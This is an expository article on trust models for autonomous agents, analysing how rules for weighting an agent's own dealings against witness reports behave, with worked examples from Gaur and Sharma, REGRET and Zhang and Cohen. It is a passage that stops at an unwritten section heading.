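# Weighting direct experience against third-party reputation in trust models for autonomous agents

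## Two sources of evidence and the rule that combines them

A trust model is a procedure an autonomous agent uses, before dealing with another agent, to estimate how well that agent will behave. The agents may be programs that buy and sell goods, radios that share a frequency band, or AI systems that hand tasks to one another. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2015) traces trust as a measurable quantity in computer science back to a 1994 work by Marsh. Most models since then have drawn on two kinds of evidence: the agent's own past dealings and the opinions of others. The two often disagree, so a model needs a rule for how much each counts. In some models, that rule changes as the agent gains experience.

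Take a buyer agent that has dealt with one seller three times, with a good result each time. Twenty other buyers know the same seller, and the first buyer can ask them about it. Suppose that each of them reports five dealings, four good and one bad, which makes 80 good outcomes in 100. The seller here is the *counterparty*, the agent whose reliability is in question. Each of the twenty is a *witness* (some papers say "advisor"). From its own three dealings the buyer forms an estimate of the seller called the *individual reputation*, I. From the twenty reports it forms a second estimate, the *shared reputation*, S. The blend of the two is the *overall reputation*, R:

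R = αI + (1 − α)S

The *individual weight*, α, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the buyer uses only its own record, and at α = 0 it uses only the reports. The rule in this form and the names of its three reputations come from *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* by Gaur and Sharma (2011), who designed it for software buyers and sellers. Yu found that most trust models likewise average direct and indirect evidence with two weights that sum to one. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) gives an example that weights an agent's own interactions at 0.75 and its witnesses' reports at 0.25. The agent rates a counterparty's quality at 0.75 and the witnesses rate it at 0.95, so the combined rating is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.80.

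Researchers distinguish trust from reputation in different ways. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, bases trust on information that the judging agent has collected itself and reputation on the opinions of several agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for AI agents that pass tasks to each other, defines reputation as the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets to suit the context. Under this definition, an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

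R fits neither category neatly. It combines public reports with a private record, so two buyers who ask the same witnesses can arrive at different values for the same seller. R is also only an estimate. A buyer whose R for a seller is 0.79 might sensibly order a box of pens from it but not an engine, and no choice of α determines how high R should be for either order.

### Why an agent needs both

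Direct experience is relevant because the buyer knows what it wanted and what arrived, and no outsider can add false entries to its record. But the record is short at first, and each new entry requires a transaction that may go badly.

Taylor and colleagues measured how much an agent loses when it has no witnesses to consult. Their simulated market had 20 buyers and 100 sellers and ran for 250 rounds. In each round a buyer consulted ten random witnesses and chose the best-rated of ten random sellers. In the simplest version, with honest witnesses, buyers who chose blindly earned a mean utility of 0.523, buyers who used only their own records earned 0.730, and buyers who added the reports earned 1.280. The set-up accounts for some of the large gap between the last two figures. Every agent left the market with probability 0.05 in each round, so a buyer made about twenty purchases on average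 in a market of 100 sellers, and few buyers can have learned much about any one seller.

The gap narrows when agents stay longer. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents choose among competing platforms for their users, and compares a single history pooled across all users with separate histories for smaller groups. Pooling helped early on, but by rounds 101–200 the share of attention going to platforms that exaggerated differed by at most 4.6 percentage points between the two arrangements, and by rounds 201–400 it differed by at most 2.2. The platforms kept to fixed policies, so old records never went out of date. Yu reports a similar result from Barber and Kim in 2003, who found that direct evidence is more useful over the long term but that reports give an accurate picture sooner. Their study was also simplified, since it left out biased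 reports.

That omission matters because every report depends on the witness's judgement and interests. Some witnesses lie, and when half the witnesses in Taylor and colleagues' simulated market reversed their ratings, buyers who used witness reports earned barely more than buyers who did not (0.678 against 0.655). An honest witness can also mislead a buyer whose needs differ from its own. In the same simulation, buyers counted a dealing as a success only when it beat their own preference threshold, so the same delivery could be a success to one buyer and a failure to another.

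Differences between tasks cause a similar problem. In *AgentReputation*, a design for marketplaces where AI agents debug code and audit its security, Chishti (2026) argues that competence shown in one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another. A string of good patches is weak evidence that an agent can audit well. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Even if every report about such an agent is true, a buyer with a hard job would be wrong to rely on them.

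Reports can also be scarcer than in the example of the twenty buyers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports figures for ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback on them. On Base, the busiest of the three blockchains in the study, reviewers had left 122,798 feedback records on 28,592 agents, an average of 4.3 each. On Ethereum the average was 2.0, so a buyer that had dealt three times with an average rated agent would have more evidence about it than the public record contains. On the third chain, BSC, 76 reviewers had written all 29,444 records.

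Most designers have used both sources regardless. Among the well-known models that Taylor and colleagues classify, REGRET, FIRE and the Beta Reputation System combine direct experience with largely unadjusted witness reports. TRAVOS and STAGE first discount reports from unreliable witnesses, and BLADE and HABIT try to translate each witness's ratings into the buyer's own terms. The review lists no representative model that uses direct experience alone, although Yu cites a few that set the weight at exactly 0 or 1. Recent designs for agents built on large language models follow the same pattern. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent starts from its first-hand evidence and then merges in reports from witnesses it has admitted, so that the reports can adjust the first-hand view but not override it.

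### From counts to an estimate

The blend needs I and S as numbers, and what an agent has to begin with is a list of outcomes. The usual conversion comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Let s be the number of good outcomes and f the number of bad ones (the small s is a count and has nothing to do with S). The estimated chance that the next dealing goes well is then

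(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any dealings, the agent treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each outcome then shifts probability towards the rates that make that outcome more likely. After s good and f bad outcomes, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the formula is its mean. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no evidence, the estimate is 0.5. After a single good outcome it is 2/3, where the raw proportion would be 1, and after seven good outcomes and one bad it is 8/10, slightly below the raw proportion of 7/8. The agent can record a partly satisfactory dealing as a split, such as half a success and half a failure.

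*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) still applies this method, in this case to negotiating AI agents. The language model only counts the favourable and unfavourable events in the public transcript, and ordinary code turns the counts into a score. The score starts at 0.5 and stays between 1/12 and 11/12, the limits of the Beta mean when the total evidence is capped at ten outcomes. The agents do not share their evidence, which is equivalent to fixing α at 1 in the blend.

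For the buyer with three good dealings in three, I is 4/5, or 0.80. For the witnesses' 80 in 100, S is 81/102, or 0.79. These estimates are so close that any value of α would give almost the same R, but the witnesses' estimate rests on much more evidence. Under the Beta distribution, the 95% range for the seller's true success rate is about 0.40 to 0.99 given the buyer's record, and about 0.71 to 0.87 given the witnesses'. The buyer's record alone leaves a 13% chance that the true rate is below 60%. If the witnesses' record is honest and concerns the same kind of purchase, it puts that chance below one in ten thousand.

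An estimate is therefore separate from how much confidence it warrants. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, compare one good outcome in two with 100 in 200, which give the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. They define certainty as the area by which the distribution rises above the flat line that represents complete ignorance. Certainty is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The buyer's three dealings have a certainty of about 0.47 and the witnesses' hundred about 0.80, which matches the buyer's estimate only by coincidence. Certainty also falls when the evidence conflicts. A hundred good outcomes in a hundred would have a certainty of about 0.95.

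A fourth dealing shows why confidence matters to the blend. If it goes badly, the buyer's own estimate, I, drops from 0.80 to 4/6, or 0.67. The same outcome added to the witnesses' hundred would have moved S by less than 0.01. I and S now differ, so the blended score depends on α.

### The weighting schedule

The buyer's own record becomes more reliable with every dealing, so it makes sense to let α depend on the *interaction count*, n, the number of past dealings between this buyer and this seller. A *weighting schedule* is the rule that gives α for each n. For most purposes, its starting value, rate of change, and final value are enough to describe it.

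The simplest rule keeps the weight fixed. Many models do this, and Yu found 0.5 to be the most common choice. Gaur and Sharma instead start α at 0 and raise it by a small step, say 0.01, with each transaction until it approaches 1. After the fourth transaction, which went badly, with S at 0.79 and I at 0.67, their schedule gives an α of 0.04 and an R of 0.79. A fixed weight of 0.5 gives an R of 0.73, and a fixed weight of 0.75 gives 0.70. A buyer with a threshold of 0.75 would return to the seller under Gaur and Sharma's schedule but not under either fixed weight.

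The starting value determines how the agent treats a seller it has never dealt with. At 0 the agent relies wholly on witnesses, which is reasonable enough because the Beta estimate from an empty record is 0.5 for every seller. The final value determines whether reports ever stop counting. If it is 1, an experienced buyer's R would not change even if all twenty witnesses reported that the seller had begun to cheat. Speed is harder to judge in isolation, because four dealings might be plenty for a seller of identical cables but far too few for a seller of used machinery.

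Shared reputation is itself a weighted average of the individual reports, and the weights in that average are separate from α. Taylor and colleagues give one formula with a single weight on all witness information and another with a weight for each witness. If α is 0.4, the reports together have a weight of 0.6, or 0.03 for each of the twenty witnesses. If the buyer decides that ten of them are liars and drops them, the other ten rise to 0.06 each, and the total stays at 0.6. Raising α instead reduces the influence of liars and honest witnesses in the same proportion, so an agent that responds to false reports only by raising α also discounts the accurate ones.

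Some models do not separate the two levels. Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback by adding up everyone's counts, with no explicit α, so the buyer's three dealings become 3 of 103, or about 3%. They also let an agent discount each witness according to that witness's own reputation, which reduces the amount of evidence in a report without changing the balance of good to bad. If the buyer has found a witness's advice good eight times out of eight, that witness's report of four good dealings and one bad counts as about 2.1 good and 0.5 bad. When the same discount applies to all twenty witnesses, their hundred dealings count as 53. The buyer's own three then make up about 5% of the evidence, so its individual weight has nearly doubled without any new dealings with the seller.

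## A weight that rises by a fixed step with each transaction

The simplest schedule that moves at all is the straight line that Gaur and Sharma use. With the step of 0.01 in their examples,

α = 0.01n, up to a maximum of 1

The buyer's own record and the witnesses' reports therefore have equal weight after 50 purchases, and the reports have no weight after 100. The reports would lose all their weight after 20 purchases with a step of 0.05, and after 1,000 with a step of 0.001.

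The rule stayed the same through several revisions of the model. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013; first presented in 2010) proposed the same blend and the same step, and *Safeguarding Buyers with Attack-Resilient Reputation Parameters* (Sharma, Gaur and Bedi, 2016) still used both. The formula for individual reputation, the quantity that α multiplies, changed between the two papers.

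All the versions describe much the same market. A buyer announces what it wants, sellers bid, and the buyer picks the bid with the highest expected value. When the goods arrive, the buyer works out what they are worth to it and raises or lowers the seller's individual reputation. It then asks its witnesses about the seller, blends the two reputations into R, and classifies the seller as reputed, non-reputed, dis-reputed or new. Two thresholds on R separate the categories (0.45 and 0.15 in one example). The buyer prefers reputed sellers and never buys from dis-reputed ones, so α affects which sellers it will deal with next. A seller new to the whole market starts at 0, and if it cheats a buyer once before passing the lower threshold, that buyer blacklists it permanently.

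### The case for the rising weight

Gaur and Sharma's main reason is that the more often a buyer has dealt with a seller, the less relevant anyone else's view becomes. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2012), in *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers*, go further and treat personal experience as far more accurate than the opinions of others. That is plausible for a buyer with a long record. But the linear weight depends only on the number of the buyer's own purchases, so experience and reputation count equally at 50 purchases whether there is one witness or a thousand.

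The rising weight is also meant to limit the damage from false reports. Colluding buyers can inflate a seller's ratings (ballot stuffing) or depress them (bad-mouthing). As α rises, S has less influence on R, and in the 2011 paper's own test the effect of ballot stuffing falls to zero at 100 purchases.

Once α reaches 1, the buyer no longer uses S and can stop asking witnesses for it. Until then, even at an α of 0.99, it has to consult all of them. With twenty witnesses, it would send 2,000 requests over its first 100 purchases and none after that. If the main concern were to reduce requests, it would make sense to stop earlier, because at an α of 0.9, replacing S with I would change R by only a tenth of the gap between them.

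The papers use 0.01 as an example. Gaur and Sharma write that the right rate depends on the good and leave it to "domain experts", but they give no rate for any particular good and no method for finding one. Sharma and colleagues use 0.01 without mentioning experts. The figure looks more like a convenient default than a measured value. The 2011 model also uses it for a buyer's priorities among price, quality, delivery time and service, which shift by 0.01 per purchase from the buyer's stated preferences to those its past purchases suggest.

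A hundred purchases from one seller is also a lot. A workshop might order screws from the same supplier that often, but it is unlikely to buy lathes that often. In the simulated market of Taylor and colleagues, a buyer made about twenty purchases on average before leaving, so a typical buyer's α would have stayed at or below 0.2 even if the buyer had bought everything from one seller.

### How one purchase changes the score

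In the 2011 model, the buyer compares the value of the goods it received with the value it expected. If the goods were better than expected, the new individual reputation is

I = R_old + μ(1 − R_old)

and if they were worse, it is

I = R_old − ξ(1 − R_old)

Here R_old is the overall reputation after the previous purchase. The increase factor μ and the decrease factor ξ (the Greek letter xi) both depend on the price x:

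η = 1 − 1.01^(−λx)

μ = η/(1 + β)

ξ = γη/(1 + β)

The constant λ is 0.001 in the worked examples. The paper writes the 1.01 as "e", which is easy to mistake for Euler's number. The penalty factor γ is greater than 1, so a seller loses reputation faster than it gains reputation. The discount β grows with repeated dealings.

The first formula raises the seller's score by a fraction μ of the gap between the old score and 1. For a purchase worth 10,000, μ is about 9.5%, which takes a score of 0.37 to 0.43. A purchase worth 20,000 would raise the same score to 0.48, and one worth 100 only to 0.371. If we ignore β and the witnesses, gains depend only on the total value of honest sales, so a hundred sales at 100 have the same effect as one at 10,000.

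This is a sensible defense against what Gaur and Sharma call the value imbalance attack, in which a seller builds a reputation on cheap goods and then cheats on an expensive one. With a penalty factor of 2, a seller that cheats once on a sale of 10,000 needs about 175 honest sales of 100 to get back to where it was.

The formulas don't account for how far the goods differ from what the buyer expected. A seller loses as much reputation for goods slightly worse than expected as for an empty box at the same price. Tran and Cohen's earlier model, in *Improving User Satisfaction in Agent-Based Electronic Marketplaces*, handles this better because reputation changes more the further the value of the goods is above or below the minimum the buyer demands.

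The discount β is harder to justify. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 with each purchase from the same seller, so after 500 purchases each new one moves the score a third less than it would have at the start. Gaur and Sharma argue that a reputation earned from many buyers should count for more than one earned from a single buyer, who may be colluding with the seller. But a buyer that computes a score for its own use does not need protection from its own collusion. The discount would make more sense if the buyer applied it only to the ratings it sends to others. The discount also works against the schedule, since α gives the buyer's experience more weight as purchases accumulate while β reduces what each new experience adds. It reduces penalties as well as rewards. In Gaur and Sharma's figures, cheating on a sale of 10,000 lowers the reputation of a new trading partner with a score of 0.37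 by about 32%, and that of one with 500 past sales by about 21%.

Their Scenario 1 shows the whole procedure. A buyer has made 79 earlier purchases from a seller, so α is 0.79 and β is 0.079. The seller's overall reputation stands at 0.57, the new purchase costs 1,500, and the goods turn out better than expected. (The paper numbers the seller 6 when the buyer chooses it and 5 when the buyer rates it, but the calculation plainly concerns one seller.) The steps are:

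η = 1 − 1.01^(−1.5) = 0.0148

μ = 0.0148/1.079 = 0.0137

I = 0.57 + 0.0137 × 0.43 = 0.576

The witnesses' shared reputation for the seller is 0.56. The new overall reputation is then

R = 0.79 × 0.576 + 0.21 × 0.56 = 0.572

to the precision that Gaur and Sharma give. The good purchase pushed the score up by a little under 0.005, and the slightly lower opinion of the witnesses pulled it back by about 0.002.

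The schedule makes almost no difference in this example, because the two extreme weights give nearly the same result, 0.56 for an α of 0 and 0.576 for an α of 1. Even so, the formula for I shows that the buyer and its witnesses have not independently reached the same view of the seller.

### How much of the score is the buyer's own experience

These formulas calculate individual reputation (I) by adding a small correction for the latest purchase to the old *overall* reputation, which already includes witnesses' opinions from every earlier round. Most of the value that the buyer multiplies by 0.79 therefore comes from witnesses, even though individual reputation ordinarily means what a buyer has learned from its own dealings.

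The model deliberately treats the overall reputation from one transaction as the buyer's individual experience in the next. Gaur and Sharma describe it this way, Gaur and colleagues repeat the point in 2012, and the 2016 version keeps the same construction. A buyer with no record of its own could reasonably start from the witnesses' view and correct it with each purchase. If the reports entered only once, at the start, their influence would fade as the buyer made more purchases. But the model adds them again after every purchase until α reaches 1, so if the same twenty witnesses repeat the same opinion 79 times, the buyer counts it 79 times.

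The papers do not calculate how much of R comes from the buyer's own purchases, but the formulas determine it. Consider a run of satisfactory purchases. The update can be rewritten as

I = (1 − μ)R_old + μ × 1

where the 1 stands for the good outcome. Substituting this into the blend gives

R_new = α(1 − μ)R_old + αμ + (1 − α)S

The second term is the contribution of the latest purchase. The first contains whatever earlier purchases contributed to R_old, along with whatever the witnesses contributed. If w is the share of R that comes from the buyer's own outcomes, it follows that

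w_new = α[μ + (1 − μ)w_old]

The share starts at 0, because the model sets R equal to S for a seller that is new to the buyer. If μ stays at 0.0137, its value in Scenario 1, and α rises by 0.01 per purchase, the shares are as follows. As in that scenario, n counts the purchases before the latest one.

| Past purchases (n) | α | Buyer's own outcomes | Latest reports | Earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
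| 25 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 75% | 24.6% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.3% | 50% | 48.7% |
| 79 | 0.79 | 4.2% | 21% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 10% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 15.2% | 0% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 78.7% | 0% | 21.3% |

In Scenario 1, the buyer's own purchases therefore account for about 4% of the score, although α implies 79%. At 100 purchases, α implies that the buyer relies only on its own experience, but 85% of the score still comes from earlier witness reports. The share from its own purchases reaches 79% only at about the 200th purchase.

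The share stays so low because each new round multiplies the weight of the buyer's past experience by both α and 1 − μ. The latest purchase enters with a weight of only αμ, about 1.1% in Scenario 1. When α reaches 0.79, a purchase made ten rounds earlier contributes about 0.04%. Reports lose weight in the same way, but the buyer adds new ones each round at a weight of 1 − α, which is far larger than αμ for most of the schedule.

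These figures depend on the price of each purchase, because price affects how much a purchase moves the score. If every purchase cost 10,000 instead of 1,500, the buyer's own outcomes would make up about 23% of R at 79 past purchases and 62% at 100. If every purchase cost 100, the shares would be about 0.3% and 1%. A buyer of cheap goods therefore benefits least from its own experience, even though it is the most likely to make a hundred purchases from one seller.

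Two of the reasons for the rising weight therefore look weaker. The relevance argument depends on a higher α increasing the buyer's reliance on first-hand knowledge, but for most of the schedule it hardly does so. Protection against false reports is also incomplete. At an α of 1, a new false report has no effect, as Gaur and Sharma's test found, but one received ten purchases earlier still has a weight of about 5%. The buyer does save messages, although it does so by relying on its memory of what witnesses used to say.

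The problem may also spread between buyers. Gaur and colleagues require witnesses to compute reputation by the same method as the buyer. If a witness sends its overall rating, that rating also consists largely of other agents' opinions, and may include one the buyer passed on earlier. The 2012 paper's filter for dishonest witnesses has a related weakness. It discards opinions too far from the buyer's individual reputation, which already contains the opinions of the witnesses being checked.

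### Why a good reputation softens the penalty

A separate fault in the formula for an unsatisfactory purchase is that sellers with higher scores lose less by cheating. The loss is ξ(1 − R_old), so it is proportional to the distance between the seller's score and 1. Using that distance makes sense for gains, because it keeps the score from rising above 1.

For a sale of 10,000 with a penalty factor of 2 and no discount, ξ is about 0.189. Cheating on this sale lowers a seller at 0.37 to 0.25, but a seller at 0.90 only to 0.88. Leaving witnesses aside, the second seller would have to commit ten such frauds in a row to fall below Scenario 1's threshold of 0.45 for a reputed seller, while a seller at 0.50 would fall below it after one. A seller at 0.10 would drop to −0.07, which is outside the model's defined reputation range of 0 to 1.

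A larger γ would help only in part. Sharma and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that prevents a seller from alternating between honest and dishonest sales without a net loss in rating. For sales of equal value, the condition is γ > 1/(1 − μ), so with μ at 0.0137, any penalty factor above about 1.014 satisfies it. A factor of 2 is well above that, yet the seller at 0.90 needs only two honest sales of 10,000 to recover from a fraud of the same size. The derivation also assumes that the witnesses either agree with the buyer or have no weight. Early in the schedule, they may disagree with the buyer and still have weight. At an α of 0.1, with both R and S at 0.80, the same fraud would lower R by less than 0.004.

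The fault appears earlier in Tran and Cohen's 2004 model, which uses a similar penalty for sellers with positive ratings. Ratings run from −1 to 1 and start at 0. With the parameters of their simulation, the worst possible delivery would blacklist an unrated seller immediately but lower a seller rated 0.9 only to about 0.70. Even so, in a market of 160 sellers, buyers who used the model made an average of 160 of their 5,000 purchases from a group that lured customers with good products and then delivered very bad ones, compared with 650 for buyers who learned the expected value of goods but kept no reputations. A flawed penalty can evidently be much better than none, especially against sellers who cheat before they have built up a high rating.

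The earliest version of the e-market model, in Gaur and colleagues' 2010 paper, did the opposite. It made the change in reputation proportional to R, so a highly reputed seller had the most to lose. But it used the same expression for gains, so a seller at 0 could never rise, while a seller at 0.45 would jump to 0.82 after one good sale worth 1,500 and pass 1 after a second. Switching to 1 − R fixed the gains but made the penalties smallest for the most reputed sellers.

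### Keeping the buyer's own record separate

Both faults have simple remedies, and neither requires a different schedule. The first is to store two numbers for each seller instead of one. Let P be a score that only the buyer's own purchases can change. After a satisfactory purchase,

P_new = P_old + μ(1 − P_old)

and the overall reputation is

R = αP + (1 − α)S

The witnesses' opinions now affect R but never feed back into P, so α is the actual weight on the buyer's own record. Tran and Cohen's individual rating already works this way, because only the buyer's own transactions change it. *Protecting buying agents in e-marketplaces by direct experience trust modelling* (Tran, 2009) shows that a buyer using such a rating can cap its total loss to dishonest sellers by choosing the penalty factor carefully. That guarantee does not automatically hold for a score that favourable reports can raise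 again after each fraud.

The difference is largest when the witnesses' ratings and the buyer's experience disagree. Suppose witnesses consistently rate a seller at 0.20, whether out of malice or because they want something different from its goods, but the seller serves this buyer well every time, on purchases of 1,500. The buyer's separate record starts at 0, and μ is again 0.0137.

| Past purchases (n) | α | R under the published formulas | R with a separate record |
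|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Under the published formulas, a seller whose sales to this buyer had all been good would not cross the 0.45 threshold until about 116 purchases, rather than the 64 needed with a separate record. Both columns use the same schedule.

For the penalty, the remedy is to let a bad purchase close part of the gap between the score and 0:

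P_new = P_old − ξP_old

A seller at 0.90 that cheats on a sale of 10,000 would then fall to 0.73 and need about ten honest sales of that size to recover. Four such frauds in a row would take it below 0.45. No fraud could push a score below 0 as long as ξ is less than 1.

Even in the repaired record, P rises slowly. After 80 satisfactory purchases of 1,500 and no bad ones, it is only 0.67, because it started at 0 and each purchase closed less than 1.4% of the remaining gap to 1. The low start discourages sellers from abandoning a bad name and returning under a new one, but it makes P a poor estimate of how a seller with 80 good sales will behave. The Beta formula of Jøsang and Ismail would give 81/82, or 0.99, from the same record. With α at 0.79 and the witnesses' rating at 0.56, as in Scenario 1, the overall reputation would be 0.65 using P and 0.90 using the Beta estimate.

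## Weights tied to a required amount of evidence

Gaur and Sharma's step of 0.01 implies that 100 purchases are enough experience to do without witnesses. The designers of several other models begin by asking how many dealings make a record good enough to stand alone, and derive the weight from the answer. If the required number is N, the usual rule is

α = n/N while n is below N, and α = 1 from then on

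This is the same straight line as before, with a step of 1/N. The models differ mainly in where N comes from. In a few, α also depends on how consistently the counterparty behaves, how much the witnesses know, or how well the buyer can judge what it receives.

### A close relationship as the standard

The idea goes back at least to 2001, when Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, gave every reputation value a reliability between 0 and 1. They reasoned that nobody can judge an agent from one dealing or a handful. Reliability should therefore grow until the two agents reach an "intimate" level of interactions, itm, after which further dealings add nothing. For n up to itm, the part of the reliability that depends on the count is

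sin(πn/(2 × itm))

and beyond itm it is 1. In a later monograph on the same model, Sabater plots the curve for an itm of 10. It gives 0.16 after one dealing, 0.45 after three, 0.71 after five and 1 after ten, where a straight line would give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The monograph attaches no importance to the sine itself, and any curve that climbs from 0 to 1 would do. The value of itm matters more. It depends on how often agents in a given society deal with each other and on the quality of those dealings, but neither work offers a way to calculate it.

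The other part of the reliability measures consistency. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and the deviation is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, with recent ratings counting for more. The 2001 paper takes a weighted average of the count and the consistency. That has an odd effect at the start, because a single dealing is always perfectly consistent with itself. With equal weights and an itm of 10, the reliability is already 0.58 after one dealing. Sabater later multiplied the two parts instead:

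reliability = count part × (1 − deviation)

One dealing now gives a more sensible 0.16, but the product also limits the reliability of a seller with mixed results, however many dealings the buyer has had. Suppose a buyer rates every dealing as either 1 or −1, and a proportion p of them are good. If we ignore the extra weight on recent ratings, the deviation is 4p(1 − p), so the reliability can never exceed (2p − 1)². That limit is 0.64 for a seller that satisfies the buyer 90% of the time and 0.36 for one that does so 80% of the time. For a seller that succeeds half the time, the reliability is 0 even after a thousand dealings, when the buyer knows the success rate very precisely. The measure therefore does not distinguish a seller whose next delivery is hard to predict from one the buyer knows little about. Finer ratings would reduce this effect but not remove it.

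REGRET uses this reliability directly as the weight on the buyer's own record. In *Calculating and Aggregating Direct Trust and Reputation in Organic Computing Systems*, Kiefhaber contrasts this with a later design, discussed below. REGRET takes the same approach to deciding how much a buyer believes a witness. Once the buyer has enough dealings to check a witness's past reports, it relies on that check. Until then, it relies more on the witness's social ties, assuming that a seller's business partners will overrate the seller and its competitors will underrate it.

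The 2001 experiments did not test a rising weight. In one of them, simulated travellers made 45 trips and chose among 36 travel agencies that belonged to four tour operators. One traveller judged each agency only by its own trips with that agency. Another gave fixed, equal weight to those trips and to its trips with other agencies of the same operator. The second traveller learned faster and came closer to the best possible choices. Neither traveller asked others for opinions.

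In *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation*, Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues (2004) adopted the idea of a minimum number of interactions from this line of work. They call the agent's own view "confidence" and the view of others "reputation". The weight on confidence rises linearly with the number of direct interactions up to that minimum, and beyond it only direct interactions count. Each agent sets its own minimum according to how many interactions it needs to be sure that its own view is the more accurate.

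The published formula for the weight, max(1, n/N), cannot be right, because it would give the agent's own view a weight of 1 from the start and a weight of 2 at twice the threshold, leaving −1 for everyone else's. The text describes min(1, n/N). The same error appears in an earlier workshop version, *A Computational Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions based on Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues). Neither version proposes a value for N or reports an experiment, and the workshop paper states that there was no time for simulations.

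The weight α applies only to counterparties. Witnesses' opinions count according to the power of the group they belong to. α also does not reflect how much a seller's past results vary, although the model already computes this. To estimate how far a seller will depart from a contract, the buyer can take the average gain or loss in its past dealings, plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the spread of those gains and losses and n is the number of dealings. This range is narrow for a seller that always delivers on the agreed day and wide for one that is sometimes early and sometimes late, but after ten dealings with each, α is the same for both.

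Another problem is that n counts every contract, even when the buyer restricts its estimate to past contracts that resemble the new one. That restriction is meant to stop a seller from building trust on phones and exploiting it on cars. With a threshold of 20, a buyer that has bought 20 phones and one car from a seller would give full weight to its own view of the seller's cars, even though that view rests on a single purchase.

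### A threshold from a bound on error

Zhang and Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors*, replace the intuition about close relationships with a calculation. The buyer chooses the maximum error ε it will accept in its estimate of a seller's success rate, and the level of confidence c (η in the paper) it requires that the error is no larger than ε. A Chernoff bound then gives the number of dealings required.

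The reasoning takes two steps. If a seller succeeds with the same probability every time, and each dealing is independent of the others, then after N dealings the chance that the observed success rate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to 1 − c and solving for N gives

N = −ln((1 − c)/2)/(2ε²)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.025) is −3.69. An acceptable error of 0.1 requires 3.69/0.02, or about 185 dealings, and an error of 0.2 requires 3.69/0.08, or about 47. The table gives the requirement for other choices.

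| Largest acceptable error | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 47 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 116 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 461 | 738 | 1,060 |

Greater precision increases the required number of dealings far more than greater confidence does. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number, while going from 80% to 99% confidence slightly more than doubles it.

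These figures are also conservative, because the bound has to hold whatever the seller's true success rate is. Under the usual normal approximation, a buyer that wants an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence needs about 96 dealings if the seller succeeds half the time, and about 35 if it succeeds nine times in ten. A buyer that waits for 185 dealings with the more reliable seller therefore collects about five times as many as its own standard requires.

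The bound determines N, but not what the weight should be before the buyer reaches N dealings. Zhang and Cohen simply increase α linearly, so it measures progress towards a target that the buyer chose. After 47 dealings, a buyer that tolerates an error of 0.2 has an α of 1, and a buyer that tolerates 0.1 has an α of about 0.25, although their records may be identical. Which weight is more appropriate depends on how accurate the witnesses are, and the formula doesn't account for that.

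The weight on private reputation grows as n/N for both sellers and witnesses. A seller's private reputation is a Beta estimate from the buyer's own ratings, and its public reputation comes from ratings given by trusted witnesses. A witness's private reputation measures how often its ratings agreed with the buyer's ratings of the same sellers in the same period, and its public reputation measures how often its ratings agreed with the majority.

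The count for a witness rises faster than the count for a seller because it pools comparisons across sellers. In the worked example, a buyer has made 15 purchases from five sellers, including five from the seller it knows best. With an acceptable error of 0.2 and 80% confidence, N is 28.8. The buyer's own view of each witness therefore has a weight of 15/28.8, or 0.52, while its own view of the seller it knows best would have a weight of only 5/28.8, or 0.17. A buyer can thus judge witnesses without the public's opinion long before it can judge sellers without witnesses.

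For their experiments, Zhang and Cohen set the acceptable error (ε) at 0.3 and the confidence (c) at 80%, which makes N about 13. They explain that a large error and a low confidence produce a small threshold, so that buyers rely more on their own experience. They therefore make the choice that Gaur and Sharma leave to domain experts by setting ε and c, and they picked these values to get a small N. The standard is loose, because a buyer with 13 dealings is 80% sure of being within 0.3 of the truth, while the cut-offs for trusted and untrustworthy sellers (0.7 and 0.3) are only 0.4 apart.

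The simulated market ran for 60 days with 90 buyers and 18 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated in 25% of their sales and a third in 75%, and some buyers gave unfair ratings. Averaged over 500 runs, buyers who combined their own records with advice made the most profit, followed by buyers who used only their own records, then buyers who ignored sellers' reputations. This is good evidence for consulting witnesses early on, but much weaker evidence for dropping them later, because few buyers can have reached the threshold with many sellers. Even the busiest buyers made only 60 purchases, which would be ten from each of the six honest sellers if spread evenly, giving an α of 0.78. The experiment also did not compare the rising weight with a fixed one, or N = 13 with any other value.

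The threshold is also less meaningful than it looks, because the Beta estimate of a seller multiplies the weight of older ratings by 0.7 each time period, while α counts every rating in full. If each period contains one rating, the discounted record is never worth more than about 3.3 ratings, yet the buyer relies on it completely after 13 purchases.

### Asking witnesses only when the record is too uncertain

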